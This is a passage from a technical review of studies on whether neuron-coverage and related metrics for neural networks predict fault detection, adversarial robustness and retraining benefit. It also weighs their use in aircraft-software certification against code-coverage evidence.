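Their main experiment covered nine combinations of network and dataset. Six were image classifiers, from LeNet-5 on handwritten digits to ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. Two were steering networks, and one recognised spoken words. They attacked each classifier with four methods, each steering network with two and the speech network with one, for a total of 29 cases.

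For each case they built 500 suites of 100 inputs, 500 suites of 500 and 500 suites of 1,000. Each suite had a randomly chosen share of adversarial inputs, anywhere from none to all, and natural inputs made up the rest. If a metric responds to adversarial inputs, its score should rise with their share. They also built suites from natural inputs alone and compared coverage with the share of wrong answers. The size of the suites made little difference, and these are the results for suites of 1,000:

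| Metric | Cases with a coefficient of at least 0.4 | Range, adversarial share | Range, errors in natural suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.5 | 0 of 29 | −0.86 to 0.34 | −0.07 to 0.18 |
| Top-k coverage, k = 3 | 2 of 29 | −0.98 to 0.53 | −0.12 to 0.03 |
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 1 of 29 | −0.99 to 0.58 | −0.17 to 0.20 |
| Boundary | 3 of 29 | −0.67 to 0.79 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Strong activation | 5 of 29 | −0.65 to 0.81 | −0.03 to 0.16 |
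| Surprise coverage, density version | 13 of 29 | −0.25 to 0.99 | −0.21 to 0.12 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 5 of 25 | −0.74 to 0.78 | −0.05 to 0.15 |

The first five metrics count parts of the network. Their correlation coefficients reached 0.4 in 11 of 145 cases, and many were negative. In 13 of its 29 cases, k-multisection coverage fell significantly as the share of adversarial inputs rose, so a developer who assumed that a higher score meant a more thorough test suite would often have chosen the wrong suite.

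The metrics could also move in opposite directions on the same test suites. Chen and colleagues altered images for Chauffeur, one of the steering networks, by blocking out parts of the camera picture. As the share of these images rose, k-multisection coverage fell almost without exception (correlation −0.99), while boundary coverage tended to rise (0.79). This is probably partly because a neuron output outside the training range counts towards boundary coverage but falls in none of the k sections.

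Strong activation coverage did best among the five, and Chen and colleagues concluded that a neuron's outputs above its training maximum deserve particular attention. But the result depended on the attack: on ResNet-20 the correlation coefficient was 0.72 for the fast gradient sign method, which does not minimize the change to the image, and 0.14 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which does. Chen and colleagues note that the fast gradient sign method can produce images too far from the originals to be relevant to the task, so the metric did best on the images that are least useful as tests.

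### The good result for surprise coverage

The study's main positive finding was that the density version of surprise coverage had at least a moderate correlation with the adversarial share on five of the nine networks, under every attack that Chen and colleagues tried on them. The coefficients were 0.91 or 0.92 for LeNet-5 and ranged from 0.71 to 0.99 for the two steering networks. Chen and colleagues concluded that measuring how far a test departs from the training data is more promising than counting which parts of the network it reaches.

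It did badly on the other four networks, including all three trained on the more complex collections, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Chen and colleagues found two causes. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the adversarial images were more surprising than the natural ones, but their surprise values were so close together that they fell into a few buckets and added little coverage. For ResNet-50, adversarial and natural images had similar surprise values. The measure compares an input with training examples of the class the network predicted, so it becomes less reliable when the network often predicts the wrong class.

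The good results also depend on the upper limit set for surprise coverage. Chen and colleagues first set it to the highest value among all the test inputs. When they lowered it to exclude roughly the most surprising tenth, the correlation coefficient for LeNet-5 under the fast gradient sign method dropped from 0.91 to 0.08. For ResNet-20 it dropped from 0.71 to −0.86. There is no guidance on where testers should set the limit.

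On the two steering networks, surprise coverage had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of partly blocked images. On suites of natural inputs, its correlation with errors was 0.07 for one network and 0.01 for the other. The metric seems to have detected alterations to the images, which is useful for spotting tampering or a damaged camera but is different from finding the ordinary scenes that a network gets wrong.

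### Natural errors

No metric had even a moderate correlation with errors in the natural suites. Of 61 combinations of metric and network, 45 showed no significant correlation, 13 showed a weak positive correlation and three showed a negative one.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small number of natural errors. That explanation is reasonable for LeNet-5, which misclassifies about 13 digits in every thousand, but less convincing for ResNet-50, which misclassifies about 317 ImageNet photographs in every thousand. The coefficients for the five structural metrics on ResNet-50 were still between −0.09 and 0.09.

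A more general difficulty is that random suites of the same size are very similar. If ResNet-50 gets 317 images in a thousand wrong on average, about 95% of random suites of 1,000 will contain between 288 and 346 errors. In the mixed suites, by contrast, the adversarial share could be anything from 0% to 100%. A metric could therefore fail to rank the natural suites and still distinguish a good suite from a very poor one. The experiment does rule out using coverage to choose between suites that are about equally good, at least for these networks.

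*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reported that adversarial examples were spread throughout the coverage space and that coverage had no strong correlation with natural errors. This short paper used only two data sets, so the later, larger study by Chen and colleagues is better evidence.

### Counting clusters of errors

Aghababaeyan and colleagues thought that repeated errors might hide a real relation. In preliminary experiments, they had found no significant correlation between the share of wrong answers and either coverage or the diversity of the inputs. They therefore estimated the number of distinct faults in each network:

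1. Run the network on its training and test images and collect all the images it gets wrong.
2. Describe each of these images with 512 numbers, or features, taken from VGG-16, a separate network trained on ImageNet.
3. Add the correct label and the label that the network gave.
4. Compress this description to fewer dimensions and let a clustering program find dense groups.
5. Discard the errors that belong to no group, and count each remaining group as one fault.

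For LeNet-5 on handwritten digits, the procedure sorted about 9,000 errors into 85 clusters. It produced between 85 and 187 clusters across six combinations of network and dataset, which covered handwritten digits, pictures of clothes, house numbers and CIFAR-10.

To check that a cluster had a common cause, they added 85% of its images to the training data, retrained the network and tested it on the other 15%. They did this for the ten largest clusters of two CIFAR-10 networks. The original networks had misclassified all these images. The retrained networks correctly classified 67% and 69% of the held-out images on average, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters.

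The clusters therefore capture something their images share. The improvement on other clusters suggests that the clusters' causes overlap, although some of it may come from retraining alone, since a network trained a second time rarely makes exactly the same mistakes. Nobody can inspect the network to confirm that two clusters have different causes, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues acknowledge that their check is indirect.

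They then drew 60 random suites of natural images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000, for each of the six combinations. Each metric thus had 30 chances to show a significant positive correlation with the number of clusters:

| Metric | Significant positive correlations, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity of the inputs | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the inputs | 10 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
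| Top-k coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, density version | 3 |
| NC | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0 |

Of 210 correlations measured for coverage, 18 were positive and significant. Chance alone would produce about five, so there may be a faint signal, but it is not dependable. The longest run of significant positive correlations was for top-k coverage on a 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, with coefficients of 0.36, 0.28 and 0.27 for suites of 200, 300 and 400 images, but the coefficient was only 0.002 for suites of 1,000. For strong activation coverage on LeNet-5, the coefficient went from −0.29 for suites of 200 to 0.32 for suites of 1,000.

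### Geometric diversity

The metric that did best in this study does not use the tested network at all. Geometric diversity measures how widely the images in a suite spread out when each is represented by its VGG-16 features. If V is a table with one row of features per image, then

G = det(V × Vᵀ)

where "det" is the determinant and Vᵀ is the table with its rows and columns exchanged. G is the square of the volume that the rows span. With only two features, images at (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1, while the similar images (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) have a diversity of 0.01. Two identical images give 0, so the tester has to remove duplicates first. A suite also cannot have more images than there are features, which means that large suites need a more detailed set of features.

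Aghababaeyan and colleagues first checked that the geometric diversity score rises as a set of images becomes more varied. They took sets of 100 images from a single class, such as deer, and gradually replaced some of them with images from other classes until all ten classes were present. The score rose at every step. They dropped another candidate, based on how well a file of the images compresses, because it did not rise at every step.

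All 30 correlations were significant, but for four of the six combinations the coefficients ran from only 0.25 to 0.39, which Chen and colleagues would call weak. At a coefficient of 0.3, differences in diversity account for only about 9% of the variation in the ranking by faults. The results are also surprisingly consistent. With 60 suites, a true correlation of 0.3 should miss significance about a third of the time, so 30 significant results in a row would be very unlikely. Repeating the study with several hundred suites would help to settle how strong the relation is.

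There may also be some circularity, because the diversity score and the clusters both rely on VGG-16 features. A suite widely spread in those features might reach more clusters simply because of how the clusters were made. To check for this, Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered all the test images, whether correctly classified or not, and found that suites reaching more of these general clusters did not contain more faults. This is reassuring, but a stricter check would form the clusters with features from a different network.

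The result for diversity depends on the definition of a fault. Diversity predicted the number of clusters, but in the preliminary experiments it did not predict the number of errors. If errors are the right thing to count, then neither diversity nor coverage helps. The case against coverage depends less on the definition, since coverage predicted both numbers poorly.

The networks were also unusually inaccurate. LeNet-5 classified 87.85% of the digits correctly here, compared with 98.68% in Chen and colleagues' study. This left many errors to cluster, but a developer seeking approval for an aircraft system would presumably start with a much more accurate network, whose remaining errors might be harder to cluster.

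### Coverage and the robustness of networks

Dong and colleagues kept the tests fixed and varied the network. They trained 25 image classifiers, 14 on handwritten digits and 11 on CIFAR-10, with designs from four families. They then retrained each one separately on adversarial examples from each of three attacks, which made 100 networks in all. For each network, they measured coverage on the standard test images and compared it with two estimates of robustness. The study took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

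One of the estimates, the Lipschitz constant, limits how much a network's outputs can change for a given change in its input, so a lower constant means a more robust network. For an ordinary layer, the sizes of the weights going into each neuron are added up, and the largest total is used. The constant for the network is the product of these totals over all the layers. In the toy network from the earlier sections, the largest total is 5 in the first hidden layer (from 4x₁ + x₂) and 14 in the second (from 3a₁ + 6a₂ − 5a₃, among others), so no neuron in the second hidden layer can change by more than 70 times the largest change in an input.

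The other estimate is the CLEVER score, which uses samples around an image to estimate how far an attacker would have to alter the image before the network's answer could change. A higher score means a more robust network.

Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant and a weak negative correlation, between −0.16 and −0.29, with the CLEVER score. At −0.29, if there are no ties, the network with higher coverage is less robust in about 65% of pairs. On CIFAR-10, k-multisection coverage, top-k coverage and one of the surprise measures also had negative correlations with the CLEVER score. Only strong activation coverage had a positive correlation, and it was weak. On handwritten digits, no metric other than neuron coverage had a significant correlation with either estimate of robustness.

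Dong and colleagues suggest that the metrics are too easy to satisfy to distinguish robust networks from fragile ones. They may be right, but there is a simpler reason to expect little correlation between coverage and robustness. When every network is given the same tests, a higher score reflects a property of the network, such as how many of its neurons the standard images activate, rather than better testing. The equivalent for code would be to run one set of tests on 100 different programs and check whether the programs with the highest coverage had the fewest bugs.

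A network's design can affect both its coverage and its robustness, much as the size of a test suite affects both coverage and the number of faults found. Dong and colleagues assumed that coverage scores are comparable between designs, but their correlations for the GoogLeNet family often had the opposite sign from those for LeNet and VGG. A negative correlation across mixed families therefore does not mean that raising one network's coverage would make it less robust.

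The study is still a useful warning for certification because its results don't support using 95% neuron coverage as evidence that a network can withstand disturbances. The results don't apply to a metric meant to shape training, such as the one by Piat and colleagues, because Dong and colleagues measured coverage only after training.

### Language models

Ren and colleagues asked in 2026 whether coverage works any better on transformer-based language models, including BERT, T5, GPT-2 and a seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. The tasks included sorting news stories, judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. A transformer has no obvious list of neurons, so they had to choose which values to count. They included the outputs of the attention modules, which relate each word to the others, and of the ordinary layers that follow them, but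 left out the intermediate values calculated within attention.

Their test for fault finding has a better control than the mixed suites of Chen and colleagues. They altered texts with several kinds of noise and separated those that changed the model's answer from those that did not. Because both groups had been altered, a metric could not succeed just by detecting alterations. The texts that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless ones, so almost all the coverage they added came from their being new.

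This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' results on images, where boundary coverage rose for altered copies whether or not the network got them wrong. Results from two quite different kinds of network therefore support the same explanation for the early successes of these metrics.

The results on diversity were much better. Ren and colleagues found that coverage was higher in 26 of 33 configurations when the texts in a suite were more widely spread, and in 30 when the suite had a more even mix of categories. They conclude that coverage can help to assess simple diversity but is largely ineffective at revealing adversarial errors. They also report that using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more adversarial examples, though the increase is given as 4.56% in the abstract and 3.35% in the introduction.

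Ren and colleagues' findings on diversity seem to contradict those of Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who found a significant positive correlation between coverage and geometric diversity in only 13 of 175 configurations. But the two studies used different models, different measures of diversity and different kinds of suites. Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew all their suites at random from the same images, so the suites differed little in diversity, while Ren and colleagues compared suites that differed in spread or balance. Coverage may be sensitive enough to show that a suite lacks a whole category but too coarse to rank two well-mixed suites.

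Neuron coverage would then be a modest safeguard against a badly unbalanced test suite. When the categories are labelled, a developer can get the same warning by counting the labels. Coverage could be more helpful when the relevant differences are unlabelled, such as lighting or weather in runway images, but Ren and colleagues' text experiments do not test this.

### The metrics with the least evidence

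Sign-sign coverage is the closest neural counterpart of MC/DC, so evidence about it matters most for aviation, but there is very little. Chen and colleagues found it too slow for their main study and tested it only on a CIFAR-10 network under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Across 200 suites of 1,000 images each, its correlation with the share of adversarial images was −0.54. The other structural metrics all did better on the same network and attack, with correlations from −0.18 to 0.12.

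The other studies have no results for sign-sign coverage. Aghababaeyan and colleagues could not reproduce the published figures for LeNet-1, and the program failed on their other networks. Dong and colleagues considered criteria of this kind inapplicable to two of their four network families, and Ren and colleagues ruled out sign-sign coverage as too computationally demanding. One negative result on one network can't establish that the criterion is useless. But a developer who proposed it as a replacement for MC/DC could not cite a correlation with natural errors from any of these studies, and might have trouble computing the score.

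Ren and colleagues did include a newer metric with a similar aim, called causality-aware coverage. For each connection between two neurons, it reduces the influence of other neurons whose outputs vary with the first neuron's. The connection counts as covered if the two neurons' outputs still vary together across the tests. This addresses the weakness of sign-sign coverage, which can attribute to one neuron a change that another caused. The method is statistical, though, and Ren and colleagues applied it to only three layers of each model to limit the computation.

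Some other metrics are meant to count only what matters to the network's decision. Importance-driven coverage concentrates on the neurons that contribute most to an output, and neuron path coverage on routes through the network. This addresses a fair objection to the simpler metrics, which give every neuron the same weight, even one that hardly affects the result. According to Aghababaeyan and colleagues, the designers of importance-driven coverage found that it responds both to adversarial inputs and to more diverse ones. But those tests enlarged the suites with adversarial inputs, a design that Chen and colleagues showed to be unreliable. Aghababaeyan and colleagues could not get the program for importance-driven coverage to run on several of their networks. Ren and colleagues left out both metrics because they depend on tracing a decision back through the layers, which is often impractical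 in testing. The studies that control for suite size have therefore not tested the more favourable claims for these metrics.

### Random suites and coverage gaps

All these studies treat coverage as a score, so they are a fair test of using it as one. If a developer argues that a suite must be good because it covers 80% of a network, it is relevant that suites with higher coverage do not find more natural errors.

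Under DO-178C, however, engineers also use coverage to find particular gaps, as the engineer did in the exercise with A and (B xor C). A correlation between total coverage and total faults cannot show this benefit, because nobody in these experiments tried to explain why a particular neuron was uncovered. Earlier sections gave reasons to doubt that such explanations are possible for a network, but those reasons concern what neurons mean, and the correlations are not evidence for or against them.

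Random suites also provide little evidence about complete coverage. A correlation could be absent among suites that cover about 60% of the items and appear only when testers try to cover the last few. The finding of *Coverage is not strongly correlated* might then hold for ordinary suites but be a poor guide to a rule that demands 100%. This defence of coverage is hard to test because full coverage is often impossible for these metrics, and random sampling will rarely approach the levels at which it would apply.

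Finally, suites drawn from an existing collection cannot reveal faults on scenes missing from it. To find out whether coverage would lead a tester to such scenes, researchers must make new tests for uncovered items and compare the faults found with those from an equal number of tests chosen another way.

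## Experiments that raise coverage on purpose

Researchers can also change coverage deliberately and see whether the tests then find more faults. Because they decide which tests get more coverage, they can trace a difference in the results to its cause more easily than in a correlation study.

In the usual experiment, a program searches for errors and for higher coverage at the same time. A fair control runs the same search without the coverage goal, using the same starting images, permitted alterations and number of attempts. If researchers instead compare the results with random noise or unaltered test images, they can't separate the effect of the coverage goal from the effect of the search.

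The paper that introduced neuron coverage (NC) included a small comparison of searches with and without a coverage goal, and the search with the goal found fewer errors. Much of the early work made no such comparison, including Sun and colleagues' work on generating tests for MC/DC-style criteria.

### Adding a coverage goal to an attack

In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues ran this comparison on a much larger scale. They started from two standard attacks, the Carlini–Wagner attack and projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes repeated small steps in the direction that increases the network's error, but never goes further than a set distance from the original image. They added a term to both attacks that spreads activity more evenly over a layer's neurons. With this term, the Carlini–Wagner attack minimizes

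a × (attack loss) + (size of the change) + λ × (unevenness, summed over the chosen layers)

The attack loss is low when the network gives a wrong answer, and a is a scaling constant. Unevenness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, here a perfectly even one. If pᵢ is neuron i's share of the total output of a layer with m neurons, one way to write it is

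unevenness = sum over the neurons of pᵢ × log(m × pᵢ)

On test 1, the first layer of the invented network from earlier outputs 9, 3 and 6, which gives an unevenness of 0.09. On test 2 it outputs 2, 6 and 0, which gives 0.54, so the search would move toward images like test 1. Spreading the activity usually raises some low-output neurons above the threshold, which increases NC. The weight λ ranged from 0 to 100,000. At 0 the search is the plain attack, which serves as the control.

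Harel-Canada and colleagues used eight networks: four digit recognisers, two CIFAR-10 classifiers and two steering networks. They generated 2,095 suites of 100 images each, varying the network, the attack, the layers, the weight and the attack's own settings. For each suite they measured NC at four thresholds and compared it with three qualities that a good test suite should have:

- **Defect detection** is the share of the images that the network gets wrong. For the steering networks, they divided the possible angles into intervals of two degrees and treated each interval as a class.
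- **Naturalness** uses two standard scores for generated images. The Inception Score is higher when a separate network recognises each image with confidence and the set contains many kinds of object. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far the altered images are from the originals in the features of such a network, so a lower FID is better.
- **Balance across predicted classes** is 1 if the network gives every answer equally often and 0 if it always gives the same answer.

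Harel-Canada and colleagues used eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, which gave 64 results each for defect detection and balance. They measured naturalness with two scores that do not suit handwritten digits, so they applied both scores only to the four networks that handle other images. This also gave 64 results. They called a correlation strong if its absolute value was at least 0.7.

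| Quality | Strong positive correlation with NC | Negative correlation with NC |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Balance across predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The two columns use different standards, since the second includes negative correlations of any strength. For defect detection, only one of the 33 negative correlations was strong, and about two thirds were weaker than 0.3. Another eight of the 64 had no coefficient, presumably because the attack's success rate did not vary. The sign also depended on the network. For ResNet56, one of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, six of the eight correlations were positive, between 0.21 and 0.59. These results are good evidence that NC does not reliably predict how many errors a test suite finds, but weaker evidence that raising NC does harm.

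A more direct comparison is with the plain attack, which succeeded 65% of the time on average. With a weight of 1, the success rate fell to 53%, and it kept falling as the weight rose, down to 35% at 100,000. The coverage goal didn't help these attacks find errors. But almost any second goal would probably compete with the first. Requiring the attack to make every image greener might also lower its success rate, so the drop alone doesn't show that higher coverage makes worse tests. The added term also didn't always raise coverage. At a threshold of 0.75, it lowered the NC of one steering network by an average of 16%.

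The evidence on naturalness is stronger. The correlation was strong in ten of the 44 unfavourable results, and FID got worse as NC rose in 24 of 32 cases. Harel-Canada and colleagues show samples from two test suites, one with an NC of 0.29 and the other with 0.33. The images in the second suite are visibly noisier, and its FID is about 29 times as high.

The results for how evenly the network's answers are spread across classes are the least damaging to NC, because positive correlations were almost twice as common as negative ones. This may be partly an artefact of the design. Every suite began with equal numbers of images from each class, so if an attack fails on every image, an accurate network's answers stay balanced. A coverage goal that makes attacks fail would therefore tend to preserve the balance.

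In a follow-up experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 images of each digit, all of which a network classified correctly, and altered them to raise NC. At a threshold of 0.2, NC rose by about 40%, and the share of images classified as an 8 went from 10% to 45%. Images of an 8 activate more neurons than images of most other digits, so a program can easily raise the score by pushing every image towards an 8. Images of 6, 1 and 9 have low NC to begin with, and those digits were among the least common classifications afterwards.

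This bias follows from the definition of NC, which counts each neuron once. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a driving network with one neuron that detects vehicles and another that detects stop signs. A single picture containing both would cover both neurons, so the tester would have no reason to try a vehicle without a stop sign, or an empty road.

They write, "We do not claim that NC is useless", but warn against using it as the objective for generating tests, because a naive attempt to raise it could sacrifice other qualities. They recommend searching for errors, naturalness and balance at the same time. In aircraft software, engineers write tests from requirements and measure coverage afterwards, so this experiment did not test how they use coverage. It does apply to a developer who has to reach a fixed NC target and lets a program generate the images still needed.

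### Where adversarial inputs lie

In a short 2019 paper, Li and colleagues offered an explanation for the early successes of coverage-guided testing. They had found adversarial examples throughout the many small regions that fine-grained criteria define, while the available natural images were very sparse.

If adversarial examples exist almost everywhere, a program that searches for them will find some wherever the coverage goal leads it. High coverage and many errors then occur together, even though a search in any other direction would also have found errors. Li and colleagues concluded that the fault detection reported for high-coverage tests was more likely due to the adversarial search than to the coverage.

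A different problem is that most regions contain no natural image, so an engineer can't easily tell whether an empty region represents a rare situation or something that will never occur. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner summarise the argument by Li and colleagues that structural criteria may be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for the natural inputs that a network gets wrong.

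Yan and colleagues tested the first part of this explanation more directly. They modified a gradient-based attack to limit the change in coverage while it searched, and it still succeeded almost every time on all their networks. Raising coverage is therefore not necessary for finding adversarial examples.

They also compared PGD with DeepHunter, a program that repeatedly changes an image's brightness, blur, rotation and similar properties, using coverage as feedback. Each method generated 1,000 images for each of eight networks, which were trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 pictures or house numbers. Depending on the network, 88.7% to 100% of the PGD images fooled it, compared with 61.7% to 94.4% of the DeepHunter images. PGD had the higher rate on seven of the eight networks. The largest change to any one pixel was roughly 3 to 100 times smaller with PGD.

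The second measure is unfair to DeepHunter, as Yan and colleagues partly acknowledge. Rotating a picture slightly can change some pixels from black to white, but a person would see the same object. The comparison of success rates also has a weakness, because PGD follows the network's gradient and DeepHunter does not, so the two programs differ in more than their use of coverage. The result shows that PGD is a better tool than DeepHunter for finding adversarial examples, but only running DeepHunter without its coverage feedback would show whether the feedback helps.

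The experiment that used NLC to guide a search came closer to this control, and it favoured coverage: the guided search produced far more errors than random alteration did. Even Kim and colleagues, who reject NLC as a criterion, accept it as a guide for test generators. The latest result for language models, by Ren and colleagues, is also positive but small.

Coverage guidance therefore seems to help some searches that would otherwise be random, but adding a coverage goal to a gradient-based attack made the attack less successful. Neither result supports using the final coverage score as evidence that testing was thorough. Coverage can help a program choose which image to alter next even if the final score means little.

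### Retraining on tests that raise coverage

When ordinary software fails a test, a programmer can use the failure to find and fix the defect. The closest equivalent for a neural network is to add the failing inputs to the training data and retrain the network. If coverage identifies particularly informative tests, retraining on them should improve a network more than retraining on other failing inputs.

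Yan and colleagues generated a large pool of adversarial images, added to the training data the 250 that raised coverage most, and retrained each network. They did this ten times, adding 2,500 images in total, and compared the successive versions of each network. Coverage of the training data rose throughout, but no measure of robustness improved steadily with it. Across all the networks, every correlation between coverage and robustness was between -0.4 and 0.4.

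This experiment had no control group of networks retrained on images chosen without regard to coverage. Even if robustness had improved at every step, the additional adversarial images might have caused the improvement, rather than the higher coverage.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication by Yang and colleagues, added the missing control by retraining networks either on generated examples that had raised coverage or on examples that had left it unchanged. It found no significant difference between the two. This is some of the best evidence on retraining, because the two sets of examples differed mainly in whether they had raised coverage. The replication also confirmed that gradient-based methods find more failures than coverage-driven ones.

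Pavlitskaya and colleagues made a similar comparison on a task closer to a real safety application, finding people in crowded scenes. They trained YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, on 10,000 images from the CrowdHuman dataset. They set aside another 5,000 images for finding failures and altered them in one of two ways. The first was a series of everyday changes to properties such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, along with flips and small shifts. The second was an adversarial attack that makes the detector report many false detections.

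An altered image counted as a bug if the detector's score on it fell to 60% or less of its score on the original, or to 30% or less in a stricter version. Pavlitskaya and colleagues retrained the detector on these bugs. For some of the retrained networks, the altered image also had to have higher coverage than the original, measured by NC, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage or a combination of the last two. For each kind of alteration, retraining produced eight networks with a coverage condition and two without.

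The table gives the average improvement in the detection score, relative to the original detector:

| Alterations used for retraining | Tested on | With coverage condition | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | unaltered images | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Everyday | adversarial images | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Everyday | corrupted images | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial | unaltered images | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial | adversarial images | 63.5% | 67.2% |
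| Adversarial | corrupted images | 35.9% | 36.4% |

The networks without a coverage condition did slightly better in five of the six comparisons, but the differences are too small to matter. Each average in the last column comes from only two networks. The two averaged to get 63.5% scored 58.3% and 68.6%, a gap far larger than the one between their average and the coverage group's. Pavlitskaya and colleagues concluded that using coverage brought no significant gain.

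The coverage condition in this study was also unusual because it compared each altered image with its own original, not with all the images found so far. An image could meet the condition by activating more neurons than its original, even if other images had already activated all of those neurons. The experiment therefore tested whether images that activate more neurons are better for retraining, which is slightly different from testing whether a developer should look for neurons that no test has reached. The condition also rejected some bugs that would otherwise have qualified, so the coverage group may have had fewer images for retraining.

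### Protection against one kind of input

Retraining can make a network robust to the alterations it has seen while leaving it defenceless against others. Yan and colleagues retrained each of their eight networks in two ways, once on coverage-guided images and once on PGD images, and tested the results on both kinds. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Networks | Retrained on coverage-guided images: change on coverage-guided images | Same networks: change on PGD images | Retrained on PGD images: change on coverage-guided images | Same networks: change on PGD images |
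|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three digit recognisers | +1.1 to +2.4 | 0 | +0.2 to +3.4 | +9.6 to +30.3 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | +1.4 | +0.1 | −1.7 | +36.6 |
| Three house-number recognisers | +5.1 to +6.9 | 0 to +1.1 | −4.8 to −5.2 | +44.6 to +50.6 |

Retraining the eighth network, VGG-16, on coverage-guided images reduced its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images to 10%, no better than guessing. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the very large alterations in the coverage-guided images. Retraining VGG-16 on PGD images worked normally, raising its accuracy on PGD images by 39.7 points and lowering its accuracy on coverage-guided images by 1.4 points.

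Apart from VGG-16, the networks retrained on coverage-guided images still got at least 98.9% of the PGD images wrong. A developer who reported only that retraining had made a network more robust would be omitting this important failure. The results of retraining on PGD images and testing on coverage-guided ones are less uniform than the summary by Yan and colleagues suggests. PGD retraining made the house-number recognisers worse on coverage-guided images but the digit recognisers slightly better. LeNet-1, a digit recogniser, improved more on those images after PGD retraining than after retraining on coverage-guided images.

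Yan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how each method alters images, a plausible explanation that does not involve coverage. PGD adjusts individual pixels, while coverage-guided programs also rotate, shift and blur whole images, so a network trained to resist one kind of change has not been trained on the other.

Yang and colleagues confirmed that retraining on gradient-based examples does not protect a network against coverage-driven ones. The type of alteration does not fully explain this. When they restricted the coverage-driven method to differentiable alterations, which a gradient-based method can also make, retraining on gradient-based examples still failed to repair the errors that the coverage-driven method found. The cause remains unclear. Perhaps coverage-driven searches move further from the original image, or in directions that a gradient-based attack rarely takes.

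Coverage-guided tests find errors that retraining on PGD images does not repair, which could be a reason to keep them. But those errors may come from the image alterations or the program's search method rather than the coverage goal. To tell, researchers would have to retrain on images from the same program with its coverage feedback turned off, then check whether the coverage-guided version still finds errors that the version without feedback misses.

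Pavlitskaya and colleagues found an exception to the general pattern in person detection, where every kind of robustness improved together. Detectors retrained on everyday alterations improved by 60.9% on adversarial images, almost as much as the 64.2% for detectors retrained on adversarial images.

This may be because the program, when it found a bug through everyday alterations, added both the altered copy and the unaltered original to its set of bugs, and the original detector had never trained on those pictures. The retrained detectors also improved by about a quarter on unaltered test images, which suggests they had become better at finding people in general. Pavlitskaya and colleagues did not retrain a detector on an equal number of new, unaltered images, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the alterations.

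### Images that are no longer valid tests

All these experiments make tests by altering existing images and assume that the original label is still correct. That assumption is reasonable for a tiny change but often wrong for a large one. Harel-Canada and colleagues examined images from DeepXplore, the tool that introduced NC, and from DeepTest, a later tool for steering networks. Many of the driving scenes were completely white but still labelled with the original steering angle. Nobody could steer by such an image, so a different angle from the network is not evidence of a fault.

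Yan and colleagues compare heavily altered images with inputs that violate a program's preconditions. Failing on an unsorted list isn't a fault in a search routine that requires a sorted one. Aircraft software must handle some abnormal inputs, but its requirements state how, for example by rejecting an impossible sensor reading. A white camera image could be a good test of whether a system detects a camera failure, but the correct response would then be a warning rather than the steering angle for the original scene.

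Invalid images inflate the number of apparent errors, and they may inflate it more for coverage-guided searches, if those searches produce stranger images. A result in favour of coverage guidance is therefore doubtful unless somebody has checked the images. The two strong positive correlations between NC and defect detection in the study by Harel-Canada and colleagues are doubtful for this reason. Both came from one digit recogniser under the Carlini–Wagner attack, and the study did not score the naturalness of digits. The fall in the success rate from 65% to 35% is harder to dismiss this way, because less natural images should, if anything, have fooled the networks more often.

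Some programs include a check meant to filter out invalid images. DeepHunter discards an image if it differs too much from its original, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues adapted this check for their own alterations. They note that the limit is hard to set, because mild alterations rarely cause errors and strong ones can destroy the picture's content. Their program also stretched and cropped each image after the check, and in the second stage it compared the newly altered image with the first-stage result instead of the original. An image could therefore pass every check and still differ greatly from the original photograph.

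Scores such as FID are useful for comparing large sets of images, but they can't show whether a particular image is a valid test. They measure how closely images resemble other images, not whether a scene falls within the system's operational design domain. For example, a natural photograph of a motorway would be irrelevant to a network that only has to recognise runways.

Testers could avoid much of this problem by collecting new natural images that activate the neurons their tests have missed. For a runway network, they might record more approaches at dusk or in rain, keep the recordings that activate new neurons, and compare the network's errors on them with its errors on an equal number of recordings chosen at random. These images would be valid inputs, and testers would not have to assume that altering a picture had left its label correct. The experiments described here did not include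 this comparison, although it is more relevant to certification than the success rate of an attack.

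## How well code coverage itself predicts fault finding

Developers of critical aircraft software have to measure code coverage, but researchers have disagreed for decades about how well it predicts the number of faults a test suite finds. If code coverage predicts fault finding no better than neuron coverage does, the poor correlations between neuron coverage and fault finding are a weak reason to reject neural metrics. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that their negative result for neuron coverage resembles a well-known negative result for code coverage.

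### Suites of the same size

That result comes from Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They took five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines, and made 31,000 test suites by drawing random subsets of the tests that each program's developers had written. They drew 1,000 subsets at each of several sizes, from 3 tests to 3,000. They then used a tool to generate between 9,552 and 50,302 mutants of each program and measured the share that each suite detected. They left out mutants that the developers' full suite missed, so the study covers only defects that existing tests can catch.

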